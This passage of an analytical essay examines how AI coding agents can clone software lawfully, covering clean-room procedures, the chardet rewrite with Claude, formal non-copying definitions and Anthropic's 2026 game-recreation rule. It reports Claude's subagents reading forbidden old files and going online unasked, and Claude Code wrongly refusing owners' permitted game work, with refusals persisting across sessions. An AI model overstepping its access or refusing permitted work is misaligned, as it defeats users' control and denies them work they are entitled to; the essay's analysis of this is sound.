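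The clean room in this case was a control experiment that measured how much similarity the task produces when nobody can copy. A developer could run the same experiment with an agent.

### Who reads, who writes and what passes between them

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a guide by specialists in US trade secret law, describes how companies now organise the work. It calls the readers the "dirty team" and the writers the "clean team". Some companies add a monitor, who reads everything that goes into the clean room and removes anything that should not be there. Companies can also require the dirty team to link each item in the specification to a public source or to something the company already knew. The records include a written protocol, the names of everyone involved, their messages and often their signed assurances.

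Direct proof is rare, so US courts usually infer copying from the defendant's access to the original and substantial similarity between the two works. A clean room helps show that the clone's writers had no access, so the defendant can argue independent creation even when the programs are alike.

No law requires a clean process. The Sedona Conference notes that trade secret law does not generally require a clean room, and NEC won its copyright case even though its engineer had read Intel's microcode.

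The clean process also cannot make stolen material usable. The guide allows a dirty team to study protected information only if no law or agreement forbids it, and it cites a ruling that "using" a trade secret includes drawing on it to speed up research. If one agent summarised Tallybook's stolen source code for a second agent, the user would still be exploiting the secret, even though the second agent never saw the code. A supporter of the clean process would therefore refuse request 5 however the user proposed to divide the work.

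### Two agents on request 2

If the user only describes Tallybook from memory, one agent can do the whole job because it never examines the original. A second agent becomes useful when the user wants a closer match and has a licensed copy to study.

1. The user and the provider's software agree on a list of sources. Tallybook's public manual and the running program are on it. Decompiled code, leaked files and web searches for source code are not.
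2. A reader agent studies the manual and tries out the program. It writes a specification and notes the source of each item, either a page of the manual or a recorded experiment. "Send a reminder when an invoice is fourteen days late" goes in, but the text of Tallybook's reminder stays out.
3. The reader also writes tests, each consisting of an input and the result that Tallybook gives, such as the sales tax on a part-refunded invoice.
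4. A monitor, which could be a third agent with a person checking samples of its work, reads the specification and the tests. It removes copied sentences and pictures and returns any item that has no source.
5. A writer agent starts in an empty environment with the approved specification, the tests and ordinary programming tools. It has no internet connection, no copy of Tallybook and no access to the reader's session. It chooses the program's structure, wording and screens for itself.
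6. If the writer has a question, the monitor passes it to the reader and checks the answer before sending it back. The answer becomes a dated addition to the specification.
7. The software running the agents logs every prompt, command, opened file and network request, along with the version of the model, and stores the log where neither agent can change it.

Much of a clean process is easier with agents than with people. Compaq had to find fifteen programmers who did not know the IBM BIOS, whereas a new agent session starts with no memory of the last one. An agent's log is also more complete than a programmer's signed statement. But the agent that reads the original and the agent that writes the clone may be the same model, and both bring whatever it learned in training.

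### The chardet rewrite

The best-documented attempt at something like this is the rewrite of chardet, the text-encoding library whose change of licence prompted Moody's argument about software copyright. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, after translating Mozilla's detector into Python. Blanchard has maintained it since 2012, and it now gets more than 130 million downloads a month. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library but gave up because of the licence.

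Blanchard began the rewrite with Claude on 25 February 2026. He wrote the requirements and a design, started from an empty repository, and told Claude not to look at the old code or use anything under the LGPL. He recalls in *chardet rewrite controversy* that the job took five days, and estimates that it would have taken him months alone. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates the release to 2 March and describes it as 41 times faster than the previous version. The new version kept the name and the programming interface, but Blanchard released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in closed products.

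Two days later Pilgrim objected on the project's page. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, since the LGPL requires modified versions to keep it. In his view, it didn't matter that they called the new version a complete rewrite, because they had had "ample exposure" to the original code.

Blanchard conceded that he had known the code for over a decade and that nobody had separated those who read the old code from those who wrote the new. He replied that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end, he said, is code that does not derive from the original, and he could measure that directly. He used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, quotes the result: the new version was at most 1.29% similar to the previous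 release, against 80 to 93% for other pairs of versions. Blanchard later traced the overlap to three short matches. Two were routine lines common in Python programs, and the third was a coincidence between unrelated lists.

A low score of this kind does not show that the new version is independent of the old one. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, and most people would still say that it derived from the original. Blanchard's evidence about the program's structure is better. The old versions ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own score as it read the text. The new one passes the text through twelve stages in order, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. Detectors that other programmers wrote independently, such as the one in Firefox, also rule out candidates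 before scoring the rest. The *Altai* judges accepted this kind of argument, that a shared structure may follow from the task rather than from copying.

Blanchard's first account made the process sound cleaner than it was, though. He wrote that he had started "with no access to the old source tree", but the transcripts he later published show that Claude read old files in several sessions. On the first day, one of its subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) tried to list the old repository, and Blanchard refused permission. He then asked Claude to consult three old files, all mostly or entirely his own work. On 27 February, subagents checking how some old settings behaved went online without being asked and read the 567-line file that ran the old detector.

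The damage was probably small. Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier, and the version-control records attribute 510 of those 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. But the episode shows that the software around an agent has to block access to a source, because telling the agent to stay away is not enough. Somebody also has to keep a log, since Blanchard did not know the full story until he read the transcripts.

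Legal opinion has mostly favoured Blanchard. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, commented in late March that he saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use that licence, noting that nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker says he is probably right and calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious she has seen. She thinks it may have been a mistake to promote the rewrite to users as a new and independent work under the old name, but adds that Blanchard may have earned the name by now.

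Blanchard has since moved to 0BSD, a licence with even fewer conditions, which avoids the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in code that an AI model wrote. Meeker observes that the Python foundation's published list of acceptable licences includes neither MIT nor 0BSD, so the change may not have removed the original obstacle. Pilgrim does not appear to have sued.

### Malus

Malus sells AI rewrites of open-source packages, made from a description of what each package does, so that customers can avoid the terms of the original licences. The service is half satire and half business, and Meeker calls it a "not-quite-April-Fool's-joke".

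The joke works because many programmers would object even if the procedure were entirely correct. A clean room lets a company benefit from copyleft code without sharing its own improvements. Supporters of the clean process have to accept that their test allows this. They can reply that the test was never meant to prevent it, since GNU's programmers did much the same with AT&T's Unix.

Meeker doubts that the service makes business sense. The customer ends up with a separate version of the package that nobody else maintains or trusts, and maintaining it usually costs more than complying with the licence. Agents may lower that cost too, which would make it a weaker protection for copyleft than it used to be. The process may also not be clean, because popular open-source code is the code a model is most likely to have seen in training.

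### What the writer remembers from training

Critics say a writer agent is not clean if its model was trained on the original's source code, even if the agent starts with an empty folder.

Blanchard tested this on his own project. He asked Claude to describe chardet's internals without access to files or the web. Claude reproduced most of the design, including how the tables classified bytes and how the program chose between possible encodings, but it left out several detectors, got one formula wrong, and invented names for states that have only numbers in the real code. Blanchard concludes that Claude knew the design well but could not have recited the source. He also argues that a model is far more likely to reproduce text word for word if the text is in front of it during a task than if it saw the text only in training.

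That seems right as a matter of degree, but it is only partly reassuring. The Olmo 3 experiment showed that a model can keep a function's logic without its wording, and JPlag would miss a half-remembered design of that kind.

In MirrorCode, agents rebuilt programs that had passed Epoch AI's memorisation screen, which is some evidence that an agent can reproduce a program without remembering it. But a high score doesn't show how the agent produced the clone, since an agent that worked everything out afresh and one that recalled half the original could both get full marks.

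For commercial software, the risk is mostly that a model will reproduce text it saw in training, rather than code. A model is unlikely to have seen Tallybook's source code unless it leaked, as the code of Anthropic's Claude Code did, but Tallybook's help pages, sample letters and screenshots are widely available online. A writer agent drafting a reminder to a late payer might therefore use Tallybook's wording even if no one supplied it. The monitor can easily guard against this by comparing the finished text with the public original.

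### Near access-freeness

Researchers have tried to define mathematically what it would mean for a model not to copy its training data. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed the first such definition, near access-freeness, in 2023. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) restates their definition and shows where it fails.

For each copyrighted work, the definition imagines a "safe" model that trained without it. The real model is near access-free if, for every prompt and every possible answer,

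chance that the real model gives the answer ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model gives it.

The number k limits how far the two may differ. Suppose a model that never had access to Tallybook's reminder letter would write something substantially similar to it once in a billion attempts. With k at 10, the real model may do so at most 1,024 times as often, or about once in a million attempts.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two, so that no work appears in both halves, and trains a model on each half. For every possible answer, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales all the results up so that they add to one. If only one half contained the letter, the model trained on the other half gives it a tiny probability, and the combined model uses that one before scaling. The scaling factor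 determines k. If the two models' probabilities overlap by half, the factor is two and k is 1.

The weakness is in the scaling. Suppose one model has stored the letter and always prints it when a prompt describes the letter's ideas, while the other would print it once in a trillion times. The first model gives every other answer a probability of zero, so the letter is the only answer left. Scaling then raises its probability from one in a trillion to certainty. The definition still holds, but k for that prompt is about 40, so the limit is 2⁴⁰ times one in a trillion, or about 1, which allows any probability.

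The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, so keeping k small for every prompt does not solve the problem either. Cohen proves that a user who sends enough prompts may be able to reconstruct the entire training set, even when each answer reveals very little. This gap is serious for coding agents, which call their model hundreds or thousands of times in a single job.

### Cohen's clean-room definition

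Cohen's own definition covers the whole job, including every prompt and whatever the user does with the answers. It compares the real world, where the user works with a model trained on all the data, to an imagined clean room. There, the same user works in the same way, but the developer has removed one copyrighted work, and everything derived from it, before training.

A user is blameless to degree β if, in the clean room, they have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to the missing work or to any other copyrighted work outside the data. The training method is "clean" if every such user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work in the real world. A user who pastes Tallybook's letters into the specification would copy them in the clean room too, so the definition does not protect that user. It protects a user who did nothing to invite the copying and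 whose model reproduced the letter from its training data.

Cohen proves that developers can meet the definition with differential privacy, a way of adding noise during training so that no single item has much influence on the model. Two numbers describe its strength. Adding or removing one item can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The data must also be "golden", which means that no copyrighted work has left its mark on more than one item. If the data draw on N copyrighted works, the guarantee is

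κ = (N × e^ε + 1) × β + N × δ.

For each work in the data, the real chance of copying is at most e^ε times the clean-room chance, plus δ. Adding this up over all N works gives all of the formula except β, which covers copyrighted works that were never in the data.

This promise is weak with realistic numbers. If ε is 5, δ is zero and there are 200,000 works, the real risk can be 30 million times the clean-room risk. To keep the real risk below one in ten, the user's chance of copying in the clean room has to be about three in a billion. Cohen's example requires only one in a million, which is more lenient than the formula allows. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could reach somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

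Assembling the golden data is a bigger obstacle. Cohen thinks a developer could gather tens of thousands of suitable items, enough to adapt an existing model, but calls it hopeless to gather enough to train a large model from scratch. Code is especially difficult because programmers constantly copy popular functions between projects. No provider can currently offer this guarantee for a general coding agent, and it would cover only copyright.

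The definition is still useful because it specifies what a clean agent would have to be. As in the *NEC v. Intel* experiment, the test is what the writer would have produced without the original. Meeus and colleagues could determine this for a few functions because they had two versions of Olmo 3 to compare. For most commercial models, only the provider could train a second version without the code in question.

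### The reply that only copied expression infringes

Blanchard and many others would say that the writer's training doesn't matter. A new program infringes copyright only if it contains protected expression from the original. Training may give a model access to the original, but access without similarity is not infringement, and the ideas a model retains from training are as free to use as those a person remembers. Many of GNU's contributors had seen Unix code. Blanchard also cites *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which Connectix repeatedly copied the PlayStation's BIOS while developing a rival product. The court found that the copying was fair use, and the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

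The reply is largely correct about whether the new program infringes, and it explains why Fontana asked for the surviving material first. (Whether a provider may train on the code is a separate dispute.) But copying from memory can still infringe, because US courts treat unconscious copying as copying. In 1976, a judge found that George Harrison had unconsciously taken the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from an earlier hit. A user whose agent reproduces protected code from training could be liable without knowing the code existed.

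The reply also works only if somebody can compare the two programs. Anyone could do this for chardet, because both versions were public. Only Tallybook's maker has its source code, so neither the user nor the provider can run JPlag on it. The maker could see the clone's code in a lawsuit and point to every resemblance. The user's best evidence would then be the specification, the log and the tests, which show how the agent arrived at each part. Process therefore matters more for commercial software than it did for chardet, though the model is less likely to have memorized the code.

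The full procedure would still be excessive for most requests. If a shop owner describes an invoicing program and uses the clone in the back office, the agent only needs to avoid forbidden sources and save its log, both of which take almost no effort. Two separate agents and a monitor make sense when the user plans to sell the clone or release it publicly, or wants it to match the original closely. The original's maker then has more reason to sue, and the user can no longer attribute the resemblance to a short description.

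## The view that agents should not recreate a specific product

The no-recreation view is that an agent should not recreate a specific existing product for someone who does not own it, even if the agent never sees the original code. The agent can still build other programs of the same kind. A clean process can show where a clone came from, but the clone may still nearly duplicate somebody's product. Phoenix's BIOS, for example, sold because it did what IBM's did.

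If applied to all software, this view would rule out request 2, which asks for a program with Tallybook's features and a new design. The function-is-free and clean-process views both allow that request. This view would still allow request 1, because a program that only reads Tallybook's files does not recreate Tallybook. Anthropic applied a version of the view to video games in October 2026, and within days its users had run into several of the view's weak points.

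### What a finished design is worth

In February 2014 Asher Vollmer and Greg Wohlwend released *Threes*, a phone game in which players slide numbered tiles together. They had worked on it for about fourteen months, much of it spent on rules and themes they later dropped. Imitations appeared within weeks. Gabriele Cirulli wrote the best known, *2048*, in a weekend, starting from another imitation.

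A player can learn the rules of *Threes* in five minutes, but its designers needed more than a year to find them. People who think an agent should decline to recreate a specific product argue that most of a design's value lies in this search, and that a copyist gets the result without going through the failed attempts. The same could be true of Tallybook. Suppose it reminds late payers after fourteen days because its maker tried seven and thirty and watched what customers did. A clone would use the right number without any of that testing. With an agent, a user can get a clone just by naming the product, without the programming Cirulli had to do for his game.

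One objection is that US copyright law does not reward effort alone. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the work of compiling a telephone directory did not earn a copyright in its listings. *2048* also has a different rule for merging tiles, and many people enjoyed it for free.

Supporters can accept all of this and still hold that an agent shouldn't do the copying on request, even if it is legal, much as a game designer might turn down a job copying a colleague's game. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the agent, since a provider's rule applies to all of its customers at once. A better reply is that refusal is only a small inconvenience for most people, because the agent can offer an original game of the same kind and start building it straight away. This reply is much weaker for a shop owner who needs Tallybook's sales-tax reports than for someone who wants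 something to play.

The other argument for the rule is that an agent can follow it. To apply the *Altai* test, a court needs the source code of both programs and usually expert witnesses, but an agent can often tell from the first message that the user wants a copy of a particular game.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's general guidance on how Claude should behave, partly supports this argument. It mostly favours good judgement over fixed rules, but says rules make most sense where mistakes would do severe harm, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Copying a puzzle game wouldn't do severe harm. But the other two conditions fit reasonably well, because copyright is difficult even for judges and a user who wants a copy has every reason to call it original.

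Askell and colleagues also warn that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm. They add that a narrow rule can change a model's behaviour well beyond the cases it was written for, especially if nobody explains it. Anthropic's rule about games was very short and had no explanation.

### Two sentences in Claude Code's prompt

The timing probably had a lot to do with the abilities of Anthropic's newest models. Earlier models could produce something that looked like a game, but in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was also good at 3D modelling, music and game design. Within a few weeks he had made four games he enjoyed playing, without looking at the code. Anyone could use the same model to copy a game, and some small studios withdrew their demos because they feared this would happen.

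Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for sessions running on Opus 5.5. A system prompt is text that the provider puts before the user's messages in every session. One of the new sentences was an instruction to go ahead with original games, genre games, and games based on the user's own designs and assets. The other began "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game" and also applied to recreations that the user had renamed or described as original.

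Anthropic did not announce this rule. Parreno (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* that a YouTuber who posts as Chasm found the wording and published it on X. According to Chasm, the text came from Anthropic's servers under a flag called "tengu_heron_brook", and users had no setting to turn it off. Such a flag lets a company change how installed software behaves without releasing a new version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that Claude Code's list of changes did not mention the rule.

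Addy Osmani, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed the rule on X on 30 October. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reproduces his post. He explained that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". He wrote that the company wanted original games and genre games to keep working, and he asked users to send him any case where Claude refused to work on something that belonged to them.

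Concern about infringement justifies only part of the rule against recreating a specific product. A game with the same mechanics as an existing one, but new code, art and levels, may infringe nobody's rights, yet an agent could easily count it as a recreation. A supporter would say the rule is deliberately broader than infringement, because a rule against infringement alone would require the legal analysis it was supposed to avoid.

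Parreno's headline described the rule as a crackdown on ports and decompilations, but the two sentences mention neither. A port of somebody else's game would presumably count as a recreation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had promoted a project of roughly this kind in a talk at its San Francisco developer conference about a single developer who revived an online game from 1999. Claude explored the original Visual Basic 6 game, built tools for the job and ported it to modern technology. Under the October rule, Claude Code could do this for the game's owner but not for a fan. The published summary of the talk does not specify whether the developer was the owner or a fan.

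Users soon found that Claude Code might refuse even if they named a game only to explain how their own should play. Osmani conceded that the rule had been too broad. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* quotes him as saying that Claude Code had resisted "game projects it should have just built". He announced a correction in version 2.1.317, which *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, dates to 4 November, Beijing time. Users can now refer to an existing game when they describe the mechanics they want. Claude still declines outright requests for a copy, but it offers to build an original game that gives a similar experience.

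The table compares the two versions.

| What the user asks for | Rule of late October | Since version 2.1.317 |
|---|---|---|
| A game in a genre, with no model named | Build it | Build it |
| An original game that plays like a named one | Build it, though Claude Code sometimes refused | Build it |
| A copy of a named game | Decline | Decline, and offer an original game with a similar feel |
| A game from the user's own designs and assets | Build it, though some users reported refusals | Build it, and users can report wrong refusals |
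| A copy of an office program | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic does not appear to have changed the rule again since, though Osmani said the company would keep refining it. 凤凰网 reports that he again asked developers to tell him when Claude refused to work on their own games.

### The wargame developer

The most detailed complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. In a 30 October post on Claude Code's public issue tracker, which Constantin describes, the developer wrote that Claude Code had started refusing this work, citing an instruction against reproducing games. They argued that a blanket rule "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work" for a game's owner. They wanted Anthropic to aim the rule at real copyright infringement and give professionals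 some way to verify themselves.

Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy covered all customers without exception. This seems to conflict with the rule, which allows for a user's own designs, and with Osmani's offer to look at refusals. The developer's two support tickets eventually reached human staff, and the developer also filed an appeal.

The strength of the complaint depends on what the clients own. Someone who buys a boxed wargame owns that physical copy, but the publisher or designer normally keeps the copyright in the map's artwork and the rulebook's text. A client who holds those rights can commission a digital version from anyone, but one who only owns a copy has a much weaker claim, although the rules of play are free to copy. One commenter on the thread argued similarly that work for anyone except the rights holders was no different from any other reverse-engineered port.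 Claude Code had no way to find out whether its clients held the rights.

In an update, the developer said that Claude Code had kept working after the rule reportedly arrived, and stopped only when they asked it to check whether the rule affected their projects. After that, it also refused in new sessions on the same code. Another commenter suggested that the refusal had been saved in the project's memory (notes the agent keeps between sessions) or its Git history (the record of past changes to the code). The developer said they would try to clear it.

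A plausible explanation is that the rule had little influence during ordinary programming tasks because they gave the agent no particular reason to ask whether the project was based on a published game. The developer's question made it compare the project with the rule's wording, and on a literal reading, a faithful digital version of a board game recreates a specific existing game. This is one developer's account, so it can't show how common the problem was. But if it is typical, the rule mostly hinders people who check whether they are complying with it, since those who don't ask can finish their work.

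The November correction probably does not help this developer much, because it concerns people who name a game as a reference for something original, and these clients want the particular game they already have.

### Other refusals in the same weeks

At about the same time, users reported that Claude was blocking reverse engineering, including harmless tasks and work with the popular tool Reverse Engineer Anything. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* suggested on 31 October that these blocks might be linked to the game rule. Two days later, *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported that Tom's Hardware had heard directly from users whose reverse-engineering work Claude had blocked. But Osmani's confirmation covered only recreating games.

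According to Constantin, Claude Code's safeguards against hacking flagged the work of two other developers, one writing anti-cheat code and the other doing a security review, although both were working on their own games. Anti-cheat code checks for tampering with a running program, so it can look much like the tools it is meant to detect.

Nobody has confirmed that the two sentences about games caused any of these blocks, and there is some reason to doubt it. The sentences do not mention reverse engineering or security, and Anthropic had separate safeguards for security work. The cause matters for judging the rule, because if those safeguards were responsible, rewording the rule about games would not have prevented the blocks.

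### What the written policies forbid

Osmani appealed to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses the company's products. In late November 2026, the policy forbade users to "infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party" but had no clause about software clones. The ban plainly covers request 5, which involves stolen source code, but not request 2 if the agent writes its own code and text.

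Some other clauses in the policy affect clones indirectly. Users may not help produce counterfeit goods, which could apply to request 3 if the similar name and screens would fool buyers. They also may not "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". This seems to count against request 4 because Tallybook's terms forbid decompilation, but it is unclear whether the clause is meant to cover terms a court would not enforce.

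Anthropic protects its own products more broadly. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers to use its services to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services". A subscriber who asks Claude Code to build a rival coding agent therefore breaks the terms even if the rival looks and works nothing like Claude Code. The terms also forbid reverse engineering Anthropic's services, except where the law overrides the ban.

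Critics can fairly call this lopsided, because a customer may use Claude to compete with Adobe but not with Anthropic. Defenders usually reply that any company can put the same clause in its own terms, and that many do. But a contract binds only the people who accept it. Tallybook's maker cannot use one to stop someone who has never been a customer, whereas anyone who wants Claude's help to compete with Anthropic has to accept Anthropic's terms first.

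Other large providers have also forbidden infringement in general terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited attempts to infringe other people's intellectual property rights, and Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI barred violations of those rights. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, had a section on respecting creators and their rights, which used the reproduction of song lyrics as an example. Both companies' terms on competition were narrower than Anthropic's at that time. OpenAI barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google had a similar restriction for developers who used its Gemini models. These restrictions did not cover a rival invoicing program or code editor, since neither is a model. Providers revise these documents often, so some of the wording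 may have changed.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an optional filter that compares its suggestions, together with about 150 characters of the surrounding code, with public code on GitHub and blocks those that match. This can catch lines copied from an open-source program, but it doesn't apply to a game that an agent has recreated in new code, which is the case Anthropic wrote its two sentences for.

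### Where a genre ends and a game begins

The no-recreation view fits Request 6 better than any of the others. A small studio has released a demo of an unfinished game, and a user wants the agent to recreate it with new art. Under both versions of Anthropic's rule, Claude Code should decline. New art removes the most visible copying, but the copy would still have the original's level layouts, the order in which the player learns each trick, and the hundreds of small adjustments that make the controls feel right. The user could also start selling the copy before the studio finishes the original. If the agent offers to make an original game in the same genre instead, the user loses very little.

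However, a determined user can ask for the same thing in pieces. Since November, users may name the demo as a reference and describe its mechanics, but the published accounts of the rule include no limit on how many mechanics they may list before the result becomes a copy. Genre is not much help in setting that limit, because many genres began as imitations of one game. People called the first-person shooters of the mid-1990s "*Doom* clones", and roguelikes are named after the 1980 game *Rogue*. An agent that strictly applied the October wording in 1994 might have refused to help build some of the games that turned *Doom* into a genre.

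A more practical test is whether the agent needs to check its work against the original. If it can work from the user's description and a general knowledge of how such games play alone, it is building a game in a genre, even if the user got the idea from the demo. If it has to open the demo, measure how high the character jumps and adjust its own version until the two match, it is recreating the game. MirrorCode's agents rebuilt their target programs this way.

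This test fails for very simple games. A sentence or two can describe *2048* completely, and a model whose training data included it thousands of times does not need to open it. The word "existing" is also too broad, since it covers chess and *Pong*, which generations of students have rebuilt as a programming exercise. Presumably Anthropic does not want Claude to refuse either of them, but the reasons (nobody owns chess, and a student's *Pong* harms no one) are not in the two sentences. The agent has to use its own judgement to supply them, so the rule is less simple than it looks, though still simpler than copyright law.

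### Games but not office software

Osmani's stated reason, that Claude should not help people infringe, would apply to any kind of software. But the rule would not have stopped Brandon Thomas, who used the same model to build ArtCraft's replacements for seven Adobe programs weeks before the rule appeared.

There are good reasons to treat games differently from office software, whether or not Anthropic had them in mind. Much of a game is expression, including its characters, story, music and levels, so a faithful copy is likely to take something that copyright protects. This is less of a problem with an invoicing program, because customers mostly want its functions. A clone can also help customers of office software leave a product that their files and habits tie them to, but few players need to open their saved games in another company's game. And for someone who wants to play, an original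 game is often as good as a copy or better, while originality doesn't help a program calculate sales tax.

Request 2 shows what would happen if Anthropic extended the rule to all software. Under the October wording, the agent would probably refuse, because the user has named Tallybook and wants everything it does. Under the November version, the user could name Tallybook as a reference and get an original invoicing program with the same features, which is what request 2 asks for. Copying a game is clearly different from making a similar one, but that difference nearly disappears for a program that people value for its functions, once the user has asked for a new design.

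An extended rule would therefore forbid either much that the law deliberately leaves open or almost nothing. It would still cover request 3, where the user wants Tallybook's screens and a similar name, but copyright and trademark law already give an agent reasons to be careful there. Anthropic's decision to limit the rule to games seems sensible, although the reason Osmani gave for the rule does not explain that limit.

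### Proving ownership

Request 7 comes from someone who says they own a product and have lost its source code. If the product is a game, Anthropic's rule allows the work, because it permits games made from the user's own designs and assets. But the agent has only the user's word that they own the product, and under the no-recreation view the whole answer depends on ownership. If the agent accepted every such claim, anyone could avoid the rule by saying they were the owner, but rejecting them all would mean refusing real owners, who have the strongest case for its help.

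Anthropic checks its customers' credentials in other fields. The *Usage Policy* lists programmes in which security professionals and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards, but it mentions none for people who own software. A developer can write to Osmani if Claude wrongly refuses a request. That may be enough in the first weeks of a rule, but it is a poor system for a product with so many users.

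A basic check would not be hard to build. Companies that need to know who controls a website commonly ask the applicant to publish a code there. A provider could do the same with a product's website or app store page. This proves control but not ownership, though it would stop most impostors, who can't edit someone else's page. It would help less if the user owns a program from 1999 whose website has disappeared, but that person may have other evidence, such as design notes, early versions or the original artwork files, which an agent can look through in minutes. The wargame developer would need signed permission from whoever holds the rights to each game, which some clients may be unable to give.

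The agent also does not have to settle the question before it starts. It can rebuild the program's functions by observing the copy that still runs on the user's computer, and wait for better evidence before decompiling the program or reusing its artwork and name. A strict supporter of the no-recreation view would object that this already gives a possible impostor a clone. For an ordinary business program, the impostor gains only what request 2 would have given them anyway. For an unreleased game, it makes sense to ask for proof first, because the design is most of what a thief would want.

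## The view that the user should decide and answer for the result

People who hold this view think an agent shouldn't have to check whether the user in request 7 owns the program. They think the agent should do the work, and if the user was lying, the real owner can sue the user. They would treat most of the other requests the same way, because the user usually knows far more than the agent about whether a clone is lawful, and is the one who will have to defend it.

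### Facts the agent cannot see

In request 3, the user wants Tallybook's features with the same screens and a similar name. They may plan to sell the program to Tallybook's customers, but they may also work for Tallybook's maker and need a mock-up, or want to train new office staff without giving them access to the real accounts. In request 4, whether the ban on decompilation holds depends on the user's country and purpose. The agent can ask about all this, but it can't verify the answers.

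A court is in a much better position than an agent to judge whether a clone infringes, because it hears from both sides, can order each of them to hand over documents, and examines a finished program instead of a request for one. Supporters add that if an agent helps someone infringe, the owner of the original software can ask a court for damages and an order to stop distribution. If the agent refuses a lawful request, however, the user has nobody to sue and may never find out that the refusal was a mistake.

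That argument depends on owners being able to afford to go to court. The small studio in request 6 probably can't pay for a full copyright suit. Since 2022 the United States has had a small-claims board for copyright, which can award up to $30,000, but the person accused can opt out. And if the user has already posted the copied game anonymously and for free, the studio may have nobody to collect from and no way to recall the copies.

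### Compilers and contractors

Supporters of the user-decides view see no reason to expect an agent to ask for proof of ownership, since it turns instructions into software as a compiler does. A compiler translates source code into machine code whoever owns the source code, and a text editor will save a pirated novel like any other text. Nobody wants either program to ask for proof of ownership first.

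A user decides less with an agent than with a compiler. A compiler works in a fixed way on source code that somebody has already written, so a person has made every choice that could infringe. A user who asks an agent for "something like Tallybook" has made hardly any of those choices, because the agent picks the sources, drafts the reminder letters and lays out the screens. It would be odd, for example, to say that Blanchard decided to consult the old chardet file that subagents read on their own initiative.

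In this respect an agent is more like a contractor, who agrees on a result with the client and then chooses how to achieve it. A contractor doesn't normally audit the client's business plans. But a contractor who pastes in somebody else's code is liable for it, even if the client told them to do it.

The comparison suggests that users can reasonably answer for their own plans and for what they say about themselves, but not for steps the agent takes on its own. It also makes request 5 an easy case, because the user has admitted taking the source code and the agent can't claim not to know this most important fact.

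### Law-following AI and its critics

Some legal scholars would go further and build agents that refuse to break the law for anyone. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that an agent should be loyal to the people it works for, but only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, quotes their point that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, already assumes that those people must obey the law themselves.

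The proposal has a narrower focus than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They worry that an official may refuse an unlawful order partly from fear of prison, which an AI model doesn't have, while immunity rules make it hard to sue the state afterwards. Of the seven requests, only request 5 comes close to these concerns, because US law makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for commercial gain or to knowingly receive a stolen one. Requests 2 and 3 raise civil questions, and the answers depend on details that often don't exist until the agent has written the program.

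One difficulty is that the law currently places duties on persons, not on AI agents, as O'Keefe (2025) concedes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. O'Keefe and colleagues would solve this by having the law impose duties on agents directly. Until then, a provider can ask whether a person would break the law by doing the same thing. This test works less well for offences that depend on a state of mind, because concepts such as intent do not carry over easily to AI systems (*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026).

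*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records the doubts of more than forty scholars who discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. Some participants thought that ordinary liability, adapted from the rules for employers and corporations, would give private users of agents enough reason to behave. Others replied that insurers will pay many of the claims, so liability makes companies more careful only if insurers price the risk well, which they do not seem to have done for cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability alone is not enough for governments. The user-decides view is therefore strongest for private disputes between companies and their customers, which are the kind most clones lead to.

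Participants also worried about perfect enforcement. People resent it even for laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may have written some rules without expecting anyone to apply them to every case. Software licences contain many such rules. If agents enforced every clause, vendors would gain more control over their customers than they have ever had in practice.

Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* describes a related mistake, in which an AI model refuses to help a user get around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. Tallybook's ban on decompilation could be such a rule, since an agent that always obeyed it would refuse some work that EU law specifically protects.

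### Who infringes when the agent writes the code

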